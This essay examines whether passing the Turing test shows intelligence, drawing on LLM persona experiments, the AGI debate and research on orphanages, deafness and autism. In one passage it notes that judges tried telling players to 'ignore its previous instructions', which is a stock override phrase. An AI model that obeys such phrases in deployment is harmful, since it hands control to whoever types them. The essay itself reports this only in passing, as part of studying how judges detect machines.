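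They may be right about the textbook sense, but that doesn't support their conclusion. A player in the Turing test has to answer while the judge waits. If we interrupt the learner after a thousand rounds, it holds a table that a halting program could also have produced by running the same thousand rounds and stopping. The learner has an advantage only if we allow it unlimited time. It also doesn't need social interaction, since it gets all its information by running programs. Even a proof that learning differs from computation wouldn't settle whether a machine must learn from people.

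The argument about culture is much better. Conversation depends on a huge body of knowledge specific to a time and place, which people accumulate as they grow up and no designer could write down. Edmonds and Gershenson also borrow the hypothesis that human intelligence evolved for social life, and infer that engineers cannot get a machine's individual intelligence working first and make it part of a culture afterwards.

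In a concession that turned out to be important, they say that once a machine has learned a culture, engineers could "compile" the result into a fixed program that might pass a single short test. But the program would have stopped learning, so it would struggle when later conversations referred back to earlier ones. They compare it to a patient who seems quite normal at first but can no longer form new memories.

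### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The machines that eventually passed were large language models. These programs learn from enormous quantities of text to predict how a text continues, and developers then adjust them using feedback. Jones and Bergen (2026) describe the experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*; they first released results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. This produced 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

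The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 from Meta, and a reconstruction of ELIZA. Before each conversation, the language models received a prompt, which is a text of instructions. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. A longer prompt also gave it the persona of a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after testing five prompts on seven models.

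The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge took it for the person. Random guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
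| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. They recognise that a machine could meet this criterion because bored judges guessed at random, or because there were too few games to detect a real difference. To check for guessing, they included ELIZA. Judges identified it correctly in 77% of its games, so the judges were paying at least some attention. GPT-4.5 with the persona avoids both problems because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because its 45% win rate against the students is compatible with chance but also with the students having a slight edge.

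If judges had to be wrong only three times in ten, the far more lenient figure in Turing's prediction, GPT-4.5 and Llama would pass overall even without a persona, and ELIZA would very nearly pass with the Prolific judges.

### Longer games and newer models

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. The win rates of Llama and ELIZA were each about ten percentage points lower than in the earlier Prolific games, but judges still could not reliably tell GPT-5 or Llama from a person. Judges and players exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before, but within the longer games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than the others.

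All these games were in English, with American judges in the original experiments. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a test in Finnish, which they expected the machine to fail. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Earlier research had also found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had difficulty passing as majority Finns. Judges put each question to GPT-5.2 and a human participant, saw both answers together, and could take as long as they liked. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, the final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

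The model therefore passed, although the researchers had predicted it would fail. But the result is imprecise because there were only 36 final verdicts. A rough calculation from the researchers' figures suggests that such judges might really be right about two times in three. The average judge asked only about five questions, so the games were less searching than their length suggests. The researchers also told the model how long the human answer was, so that it could write one of similar length, and they don't know how much this helped.

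Machines have done less well in other tests. Jones and Bergen mention earlier three-party tests with older language models, in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a person or a model with a persona. Players were right in 60% of the games against a model. Machines are easier to recognise when the partners speak instead of typing. In the spoken dialogues studied in *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of the conversations between a person and a machine.

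*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested language models as judges, giving them pairs of written dialogues and asking which one was between humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 76%. So machines' messages often differ from people's in ways that a reader could use to tell them apart, even when a person in the middle of a conversation doesn't notice.

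### Style and reasoning

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, although it presumably did not improve the model's knowledge of history or ability in mathematics. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges. The two programs are very unlikely to have been almost equally good at reasoning, so the judges must have been responding mainly to something other than reasoning ability.

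Judges made small talk about the players' jobs or what they had done that day in 61% of the games, and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned language style, such as a typing error, and then the flow of the conversation. Some could only say that one player felt right.

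Knowledge could even count against a player. Judges tended to be right when they took a player for human because it didn't know something "any AI should know". Turing foresaw this when he said that a machine would have to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the player to ignore its previous instructions, though it is unclear whether these methods helped or skilful judges just happened to prefer them.

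Jones and Bergen think that slang and typing errors alone could not make a model pass, because the judge compares the machine with a real person in every game, so it has to seem more human than about half of the people it is compared with. That seems right, since a program that wrote perfect slang but lost track of the conversation would presumably do badly. However, nobody gave ELIZA the persona, so the experiment didn't test how well a very simple program would do with style alone. Most likely, a machine needs a good command of conversation to compete at all, and among machines that have it, style largely decides which ones win.

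Writing in this style is itself a social achievement. The basic prompt told GPT-4.5 to convince the judge, but the model didn't work out how. Jones and Bergen supplied the missing knowledge by writing the persona, so part of the social competence was arguably theirs. The Finnish experiment weakens this objection because the model wrote almost all of its own prompt. Segersven and Henttonen described their study to it, asked for a suitable prompt, and added only the required length. The model's instructions were to seem ordinary rather than intelligent, to use incomplete sentences, and to avoid understanding everything too quickly.

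Those instructions worked very well on the Finnish judges. In 23 exchanges, a judge gave colloquial language as the reason for thinking a player was human. Only 2 of those judgments were correct, and 15 were wrong. In most cases, the colloquial Finnish came from the model. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier studies that used the same game to test whether one group of people could pass for another. The judges in this study lost partly because they had an outdated idea of what machines can write.

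Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the Turing test measures whether a player can convincingly present itself as a member of a particular social world. They don't consider this ability trivial, since people usually acquire it by taking part in a community for years. It also varies from one community to another. In an earlier test on rock climbing, a model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. Such results are much better evidence about social competence than about whether a machine can find a proof or plan a journey.

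### The prediction after the experiments

Edmonds and Gershenson were largely right that nobody would design a machine that passes the Turing test. Engineers wrote the procedure by which language models learn, but they did not write the information the models learned about student life in San Diego or how Finns text one another. Their prediction was about machines like ELIZA, which failed the test and whose rules Weizenbaum wrote by hand.

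They were less successful in predicting how such a machine would be brought up. The models absorbed a great deal of human culture without living in a society, making friends or going to school. They only read about these things, which is not social interaction. Developers do adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, which is a limited form of interaction, and the writers of the training texts had interacted with each other. But a machine can evidently learn to pass, at least for 15 minutes, as a member of a community it has never taken part in.

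Edmonds and Gershenson could reply that they had said what they called a compiled learner might pass a short test. A trained language model is close to a compiled learner, because the numbers that encode what it has learned normally stay fixed while it talks. They were thinking of a longer test, which Edmonds had called the Long Term Turing Test.

Nobody in these experiments talked to a machine for more than 100 minutes. Within a single conversation, a model can refer back to what the judge said earlier because the software shows it the previous messages each time it answers. A judge who came back every week for a year would pose a different problem, because the model would need notes from previous meetings or some way of continuing to learn. GPT-5 earned no points for long-term memory on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. The long-term prediction therefore remains untested. Jones and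 Bergen suggest games of several hours.

Passing the longer test should not be a requirement for intelligence, though. As Edmonds and Gershenson point out, a patient who cannot form new memories would fail it, because a judge could soon distinguish him from a healthy adult. He can still reason about what is in front of him, and may play chess as well as before. If a machine failed in the same way, we would learn that its memory is poor.

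### Passing without intelligence

On 7 June 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges (33%) in five-minute conversations that it was human. The University of Reading, which organised the event at the Royal Society in London, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, because the result exceeded the 30% in Turing's prediction.

Eugene's persona was a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa whose first language was not English, so judges could attribute an odd or ignorant answer to his age or his English. The program relied heavily on prepared replies, and hardly anybody thought it was intelligent. It is not a serious counterexample to the claim that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, because its success rate fell well short of 50%. But it shows that a persona can lower judges' expectations, and Jones and Bergen's introverted teenager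 persona may have had the same effect.

In 1981, Ned Block described a more radical case, a machine that takes all its replies from an enormous table. A test of fixed length allows only a finite number of conversations, because a judge can type only so many characters in the time. Block imagined programmers writing down in advance a sensible reply for every point that a conversation could reach. The machine would converse as well as its programmers do, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster.

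Nobody could build this machine. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters. With a keyboard of 100 characters, a judge could begin with any of 10⁶⁰⁰ different 300-character messages, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument is about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. If he is right that it would not be intelligent, good conversation does not guarantee intelligence, and how a machine produces its replies matters too.

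The table has less bearing on machines that people can build. A program of manageable size cannot store all the replies, so it has to work most of them out by a more general method. This method might be intelligent or a collection of shortcuts, and Block's example gives us no reason to assume either.

### People who fail

In a three-party game, a judge who mistakes the machine for the person must also mistake the person for the machine. Judges made this mistake in 479 of Jones and Bergen's 1,023 games, including 185 of the 254 games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. They chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over a person in 31 games. Some of these judges chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

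The judges had to choose somebody, so many of these errors may have been guesses. The spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* are better evidence, because the judges classified each dialogue separately. When both speakers were people, the judges were right only 70% of the time. In 1991, at the first of the annual Turing tests for the Loebner Prize, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay for a computer as she answered questions about Shakespeare. At least one of them thought that no human being could know so much about Shakespeare.

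Nobody would conclude that Clay was unintelligent. People who think passing is necessary for intelligence may reply that she would have passed a longer test or one with better judges. Perhaps she would have, but this reply makes her intelligence depend on how she would do under suitable conditions, which are hard to specify without already knowing who is intelligent. They would also have to explain why knowing too much about Shakespeare should ever count against her.

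### Has AGI arrived?

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in the journal Nature that current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, they say that general intelligence needs breadth, meaning ability in several domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. A system can have it without being perfect, mastering every subject or working like a human brain. They don't require bodily skills either, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

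They arrange the evidence in tiers rather than proposing a single decisive test. The lowest tier, the "Turing-test level", is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals in scientific olympiads and doctoral-level work in several fields, and the highest includes revolutionary discoveries. They claim that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

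The domains that Johnson lists are mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. Knowledge of a human culture isn't listed separately, although a machine would need a fair amount of it to hold an adequate conversation. Because the tiers are tiers of evidence, a machine that couldn't converse might in principle provide other evidence of intelligence instead. The starting definition, as philosophers quote it in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is less favourable to such a machine. It requires a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". People spend much of their thinking on teaching, bargaining, consoling and deceiving one another. A machine that could do none of these things would probably not meet the definition, even if it were very good at mathematics.

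Daniel Story finds a related difficulty in the article. It defines AGI by what humans can do, but dismisses the objection that AGI needs a body as anthropocentric bias. Story says a disembodied alien might well be intelligent, but it would not have AGI by that definition because it would lack some human abilities, such as motor control. The same is true of an alien with no interest in or understanding of other minds. The authors would have to give up either their definition or the complaint about bias.

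Tim Maudlin objects that a big enough lookup table could do any typed question-and-answer task, and that only its programmers would be intelligent. He thinks we can treat people and machines differently without being biased. When a person answers well, we have good reason to believe that she does it in roughly the way we do. Similarly, a glance is enough to identify an apple at the grocer's, unless we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. So we should take into account that a team of engineers built the machine, and that it did not grow up or go to school.

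Maudlin is surely right that a machine's origin is relevant evidence, particularly for small talk, since engineers trained the models on an enormous amount of it from humans. It is less obvious that origin should outweigh everything a machine does. A proof that nobody has written before is harder to explain as imitation. Maudlin goes further and says that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. But this follows only if the models are unintelligent, which Chen and his colleagues deny.

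Other critics attack different steps. Will Conner, also writing on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. The authors had already replied to this kind of objection that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even though it spoke only when consulted. Conner wants much more argument than that. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, accuses the authors of slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and sees a bigger problem in the question they ask.

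### Rapaport's middle position

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) thinks that both sides are partly right, because the question has two meanings. If AI is the scientific project of finding out how far thinking can be computed, it has not succeeded yet, because machines still lack important features of intelligence, though nobody has shown that it must fail. If AI is the attempt to build a computer that we can talk to and get answers from, it has succeeded, and people use the result every day.

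Rapaport makes a similar distinction between judges. A "credulous" judge has a friendly conversation with a machine and either cannot tell it from a person or isn't interested in trying. An "incredulous" judge is an expert who probes the machine aggressively and measures it against an ideally intelligent human. Because the same machine can pass with the first judge and fail with the second, Rapaport thinks there is no single Turing test. He suggests it would be better to ask whether a machine consistently passes many such tests with many judges.

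Jones and Bergen found, however, that judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at recognising them. Being a well-informed user evidently doesn't make someone an incredulous judge in Rapaport's sense. But Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, and the success of judges who tried unusual tricks suggests that aggressive probing may help somewhat.

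Rapaport believes that what intelligence is matters less than whether we take a machine to be intelligent. Someone who accepts the machine-written summary at the top of a page of search results is treating it as the answer of a knowledgeable person, often without noticing. The summary deserves this trust only if it is true, and whether the machine can pass a Turing test has no bearing on that. Rapaport's view is sensible for chatbots but less helpful for a machine that cannot chat, like the theorem-prover, because people's readiness to take something as intelligent depends heavily on whether it talks. Rapaport's own epigraph, from a novel by C. S. Lewis, contains a warning against equating talking with intelligence. A character confirms that certain creatures could talk and that they were also intelligent, "which is not always the same thing".

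## People raised without company and people with social difficulties

Edmonds and Gershenson thought that a machine would need a long upbringing among people to pass the Turing test. Turing had made a bolder claim about human beings in his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, where he wrote that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power". Turing thought a man has to live among other men and absorb their techniques for about the first twenty years of his life. He may then make a few discoveries of his own and pass them on. The report was still unpublished when Turing died. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a website about him, recommends reading his 1950 paper on the test as a successor to the report.

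This is a very strong form of the developmental claim. Turing was describing how people become intelligent, so a counterexample would be someone who grew up alone and could still reason, not a castaway who reached his island at forty and went on thinking. Even poor reasoning would be enough, because Turing wrote "any".

### Turing's child machine

In 1950 Turing applied the idea to machines. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He wrote that one could not send the machine to school "without the other children making excessive fun of it", but that it would need some tuition.

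Turing argued that a machine could be educated without legs or eyes. His example was Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and whose teacher spelled words into her hand. He took her case to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

He also explained why rewards and punishments are not enough. If a teacher can communicate only through them, the pupil cannot receive more pieces of information than there are rewards and punishments. Turing imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no". The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters including spaces. Identifying one character out of 27 (the alphabet and the space) takes nearly five questions if the child cannot guess from the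 context, so the line takes about 157. If half the answers are "no", the child receives almost eighty blows to learn a line that a teacher using language could recite.

This shows that a pupil learns much faster from a teacher who can talk, but not that a pupil without a teacher would learn nothing. Turing listed experience other than education among the things that form an adult mind, and a child can find out by herself that cups break. Keller was not isolated either, since she had a family around her and had seen and heard people for the first year and a half of her life.

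### The Bucharest trial

Nobody could ethically raise a child in isolation to test Turing's claim, so the nearest good evidence comes from orphanages. Simply comparing children who stay in an orphanage with those who leave is unreliable, because families may choose the healthier or brighter ones. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, avoided this problem by assigning children to the two groups at random.

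*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) describes how the investigators screened 187 young children in six institutions and excluded 51 for medical reasons, such as genetic syndromes. The remaining 136 were about 21 months old on average. The investigators drew slips of paper from a hat to assign 68 of them to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time, so the investigators recruited 56 foster families themselves. Child protection authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and no child stayed in an institution solely because of the study.

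*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports IQ tests of 95 of these children at age 18, and of 40 young Romanians who had never lived in an institution. The table gives the mean scores.

| | Foster care | Care as usual | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IQ | 73.5 | 64.7 | 94.8 |
| Verbal comprehension | 76.4 | 65.9 | 95.0 |
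| Processing speed | 79.2 | 71.9 | 95.7 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 76.8 | 71.3 | 96.0 |
| Working memory | 81.8 | 74.4 | 97.0 |

Humphreys and colleagues estimate that assignment to foster care raised IQ by nine points. The effect was clearest for verbal comprehension. For perceptual reasoning, which the test measures with visual puzzles, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The nine-point difference probably understates the benefit of growing up in a family, because the researchers compared the children by the group they were randomly assigned to, wherever they later lived. By age 18, all but 13 of the care-as-usual group had moved into families, and more than half of the foster group had left their original foster family. The difference in IQ had been between 5.3 and 8.6 points at earlier ages, and the 2023 analysis found no sign that the effects of foster care on development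 faded as the children grew up. A 2026 follow-up of participants in their early twenties measured physical health, not IQ, and found that those assigned to foster care had larger waists than those assigned to care as usual.

The much larger gap between both groups and the children who had never lived in an institution is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned children to institutions at random. Those who lived in one may also have had worse nutrition or prenatal care.

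Humphreys and colleagues looked for which of the many differences between the foster homes and the institutions explained the effect on IQ. The quality of care in early childhood statistically accounted for 49% of the effect. Attachment security, meaning roughly how far the child treats a caregiver as a safe base, accounted for 71%. These percentages overlap, so they cannot be added. Height, weight, head circumference, motor development and hormonal response to stress did not explain a significant part of the effect. Better food is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though Humphreys and colleagues cannot rule out nutrition or better schools.

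The children in the institutions lived among other children and saw staff every day, so they were not isolated, but no adult had time to respond to each of them. The trial therefore supports the claim that responsive company in early life raises measured intelligence, which is a more moderate developmental claim than Turing's. Even the care-as-usual group, with a mean IQ of about 65, had some intellectual power.

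A study of 165 children whom British families adopted from Romanian orphanages suggests that the duration of deprivation matters. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026) reports that they had endured between 1 and 43 months of "extreme global deprivation". *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025) reports that those who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, while above six months there was a step change in cognitive and mental health outcomes. But this deprivation included much more than a lack of company, and its length was not randomly assigned.

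Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, distinguish sensitive periods from critical periods. Recovery is difficult and may be incomplete if a child misses a key experience during a sensitive period, but the effect is permanent if she misses it during a critical period. They think most of the human effects they discuss reflect sensitive periods. Harlow's experiments on monkeys also suggest that some recovery is possible. Infant monkeys separated from their mothers, some of them in isolation, showed signs of depression and made repetitive movements, but later contact with younger monkeys seemed to reverse many of these effects.

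### Genie

Genie is the best-known case of a child who grew up in near isolation. The authorities in Los Angeles discovered her in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her in a bedroom since she was a toddler, often tied to a potty chair, and hardly anyone spoke to her. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who studied her for years, found that Genie learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar. Yet Genie did well on some tests of recognising faces and objects from incomplete pictures.

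Her case is a poor test of Turing's claim, because isolation was not the only thing that harmed her. Her father beat her for making noise, she was malnourished, and she had very little to look at or touch. Her father also believed she was mentally disabled from infancy, and nobody can now find out whether he was right. Her later foster placements were unstable, which may have limited her recovery.

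### Company without language

Studying deaf children can partly separate the effects of lacking language from the effects of lacking company. About 95% have hearing parents who do not sign, according to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* (2016). Many of these children have affectionate families but can perceive little of what anyone says. Deafness itself does not seem to cause the resulting delays, because deaf children who learn a sign language from birth reach the same milestones as hearing children.

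*Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language* describes an extreme example, a group of eleven deaf people who were each the only deaf member of a hearing family. They began to learn American Sign Language between the ages of 9 and 21, and nearly all had communicated with their families by gesture. Their late start still affected how they handled word order in simple sentences after they had been signing for an average of about twenty years. But these signers, and others with similar backgrounds, estimated quantities about as well as the people researchers compared them with.

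IQ studies show a similar division. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* (2025) reports that deaf and hearing children often do equally well on non-verbal tests but differ on verbal ones, though the evidence is mixed. In *Down the Language Rabbit Hole with Alice*, a deaf second-grader who began learning sign language at three had an above-average score of 118 on a non-verbal IQ test, but on a scale of play and theory of mind she was at the level of a child aged three and a half to four.

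Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief tasks. A child watches a character put a toy in a box and leave, then sees somebody move the toy to a basket. The child has to predict where the character will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has not accounted for the character's mistaken belief. Deaf children with delayed language are also late to develop this understanding, and *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) notes that this holds even when the task requires very little language. The delay therefore can't be due just to misunderstanding the question.

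Deaf children brought together in special schools in Nicaragua invented a sign language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009) that adults from the first generation of signers, whose language had few signs for mental states, did worse at false-belief tasks than younger signers. The adults improved after learning more of these signs. They had spent their whole lives among people, so company alone was evidently not enough for them to do well at the tasks.

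Other results fit this pattern less well. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) reviews a study in which deaf young adults who had signed from birth did no better at advanced theory-of-mind tasks than other deaf participants. But the group was small, and the test was probably written, so it may have partly measured reading ability. Late language also affects skills other than understanding minds. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) found an effect on a basic numerical skill, and the 2016 study found that early signing influences reasoning by analogy.

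Language and company are hard to separate completely. A child who sits through family dinners without following the conversation has less of the company that matters for learning than a brother who can follow it. Still, these children interacted socially every day by gesturing to their parents. Much of what they missed was the information that other people convey in language, as we would expect from Turing's argument about "Casabianca".

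### Toddlers and apes

Human children may also be unusually good at getting such information. Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing amounts and using a tool. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, follow a gaze or a pointing finger, or work out what somebody was trying to do.

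Children and chimpanzees got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and both ape species about 35%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others. On their view, a toddler handles objects hardly better than a chimpanzee, but she can learn from people how to count, read and use machines, and so is far ahead a few years later.

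Critics including the primatologist Frans de Waal objected that the comparison favoured the children, who dealt with a member of their own species and had a parent in the room, while the apes had to interpret a human. This could explain part of the gap in the social tasks, but it doesn't affect the surprising result that two-year-old children did no better than chimpanzees at the physical tasks. The study supports the view that we acquire much of our intelligence from other people. We can't learn from it what a child could do without them, because all the children had grown up in company.

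Bolotta and Dumas (2022) make a stronger claim in *Social Neuro AI*. They think that each child uses social interaction to construct the ability to understand other minds and reflect on their own thinking, and that this ability is not genetically programmed. They call social interaction an "essential element" of advanced cognition. As evidence, they point out that many animals learn from one another. In one experiment, most chimpanzees mastered a new way of getting food when their group included a trained expert, while none did in a group without one. Red squirrels learn to open hickory nuts more easily by watching an experienced squirrel than by trial and error. But squirrels can still learn by trial and error, so this evidence shows that company is useful rather than essential.

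### Autism and Williams syndrome

Turing's claim is about how people become intelligent. Whether someone who finds other people hard to deal with can reason well is a separate question. The Romanian adoptees are of little help in answering it, because long deprivation affected both their cognitive abilities and their social development. Two conditions that are not caused by a lack of company are more useful.

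Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication, together with repetitive behaviour or intense interests. Many autistic people also have an intellectual disability. American public health researchers reported in 2025 that about 40% of the autistic eight-year-olds whose IQ they knew scored 70 or below. Most scored higher, and some autistic people score very high.

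In *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version*, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2001) tested fifteen autistic adults with a mean IQ of 115. They looked at photographs of the area around a person's eyes and chose which of four words best described what the person was thinking or feeling. On average, they got 21.9 out of 36 right, while fourteen non-autistic adults with almost the same mean IQ got 30.9. The groups were small, and psychologists dispute how well the test measures theory of mind. Thorndike would also have objected that photographs are no substitute for people. Still, the autistic adults clearly found the test difficult despite their reasoning ability.

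Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition caused by the loss of about 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. In most studies, people with the syndrome have an average IQ between 50 and 65, though some individuals score in the normal range. They tend to have a fairly good vocabulary but great difficulty with spatial tasks, such as copying a pattern with blocks. They are often strikingly sociable. Many will approach a stranger, look closely at his face and start a friendly conversation.

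Social ease and general reasoning can therefore each occur without the other. It is less clear that this is true of social competence and general reasoning. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan (2000), in *A componential view of theory of mind*, found that children with Williams syndrome were no better at false-belief tasks than other children with similar intellectual disabilities. Many people with the syndrome also want friends but have trouble keeping them. They show that someone who doesn't reason well can be warm and talkative, but not that such a person can understand other people well.

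The autistic results are harder to interpret because intelligence tests can themselves depend on social interaction. In *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence*, Michelle Dawson and colleagues (2007) gave 38 autistic children both a Wechsler test, in which an examiner asks many of the questions aloud, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles that needs very little instruction. The autistic children scored on average 30 percentile points higher on the puzzles, while non-autistic children showed no such difference. Nobody has established that the examiner's presence caused the difference, since the Wechsler test also measures vocabulary and general knowledge. But the Wechsler test alone would have made some of these children seem much less able than the puzzles did, which is a reason not to rely on conversation to detect intelligence.

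### Armstrong on autism and Watson

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed what autism implies for AI in a blog post, *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, which he described as "thinking aloud". He pointed out that humans are the only general intelligences we are sure of. People with mild autism plainly have general intelligence, because they can pursue goals effectively in many domains despite impaired social skills. But their general intelligence is not enough to remove the impairment.

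Armstrong contrasted them with Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Earlier researchers would have thought only a general intelligence could win, but Watson was "blatantly not a general intelligence". He had come to suspect that a narrow AI built and tuned for the Turing test could pass it too.

Watson's success suggests that a system may do well at a task that seems to demand general intelligence without having it. Autism suggests that general intelligence doesn't require good social skills. Armstrong's suspicion about the Turing test was half right at most. Tuning mattered a great deal, since the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, but GPT-4.5 was a broadly capable system not built for the test.

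Many autistic people would surely pass the Turing test, partly because a typed conversation requires no eye contact, and Armstrong did not say otherwise. His argument depends only on the premise that general intelligence doesn't automatically provide every particular skill. If so, an AI far above human level in one field might be poor in an unrelated one. He thought a superintelligence would probably acquire the missing skills "ultimately", but that this might take a long time. He also asked whether people were making this easier by building good narrow AIs that such a system could copy or co-opt. For example, a machine that could not hold a conversation might learn to use a chatbot.

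One could object that general intelligence does help with social difficulties. Many autistic adults deliberately study how small talk goes and rehearse it before a party. Armstrong can accept this, because the method takes effort and doesn't work perfectly (for example, people who have to work out when to laugh often laugh too late).

### The double empathy problem

A more serious objection is that autistic people are social, so they are not a good example of intelligence without social ability. In *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that what looks like a deficit in one person is often a failure of two people to understand each other, which he called the double empathy problem. For example, an autistic woman and her colleague may misread each other, even though only she has a diagnosis.

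Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020). They arranged 72 adults in chains of eight. The first person in each chain heard a story and told it to the second, who told it to the third, and so on. Chains of autistic people preserved the details as well as chains of non-autistic people did, but chains that mixed the two groups lost them faster.

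A larger study by many of the same researchers, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), did not confirm the result for mixed chains. It had 311 participants and found no difference in how much information the three kinds of chain passed on. Lucy Livingston and colleagues argued in *The double empathy problem* (2025) that researchers have not defined the theory clearly enough to test it properly. So it is uncertain whether a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people causes the difficulties Milton described. But in both experiments the autistic chains passed on information as well as the non-autistic ones, which would be surprising if autistic people were simply bad at communicating.

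This limits what Armstrong's example can establish. Autistic people learn from parents, teachers and friends like everyone else, so they are not counterexamples to the developmental claim. They also have social skills, even if some find parts of social interaction difficult. We can infer that general intelligence does not vary in step with social skill, but not that it would remain without any social skill at all.

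The research also suggests that if a judge in a Turing test takes an autistic player for the machine because his messages seem odd, the judge may be the one who has misunderstood. Segersven and Henttonen's conclusion that the test measures membership of a particular social world would apply to that player as much as to a machine.

### Learning from others and thinking alone

"People need other people in order to be intelligent" could mean that they need others to learn from, or that they need social skill whenever they think. The first is well supported for human beings, at least if "need" means that they would otherwise develop much less of their ability. The second has much weaker support. For example, an autistic mathematician who dreads social events doesn't have to understand her colleagues to see that a step in her proof is invalid.

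The two requirements are connected in childhood, because learning from people itself takes some social skill. A child who never looked where her mother pointed would miss many of the lessons her mother tried to teach her. Bolotta and Dumas cite evidence that imitation and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person) are among the best predictors of how well autistic children acquire language. A person with no social skill at all might therefore fail to develop much intelligence because she could not learn from others. This would not mean that every act of reasoning requires social skill.

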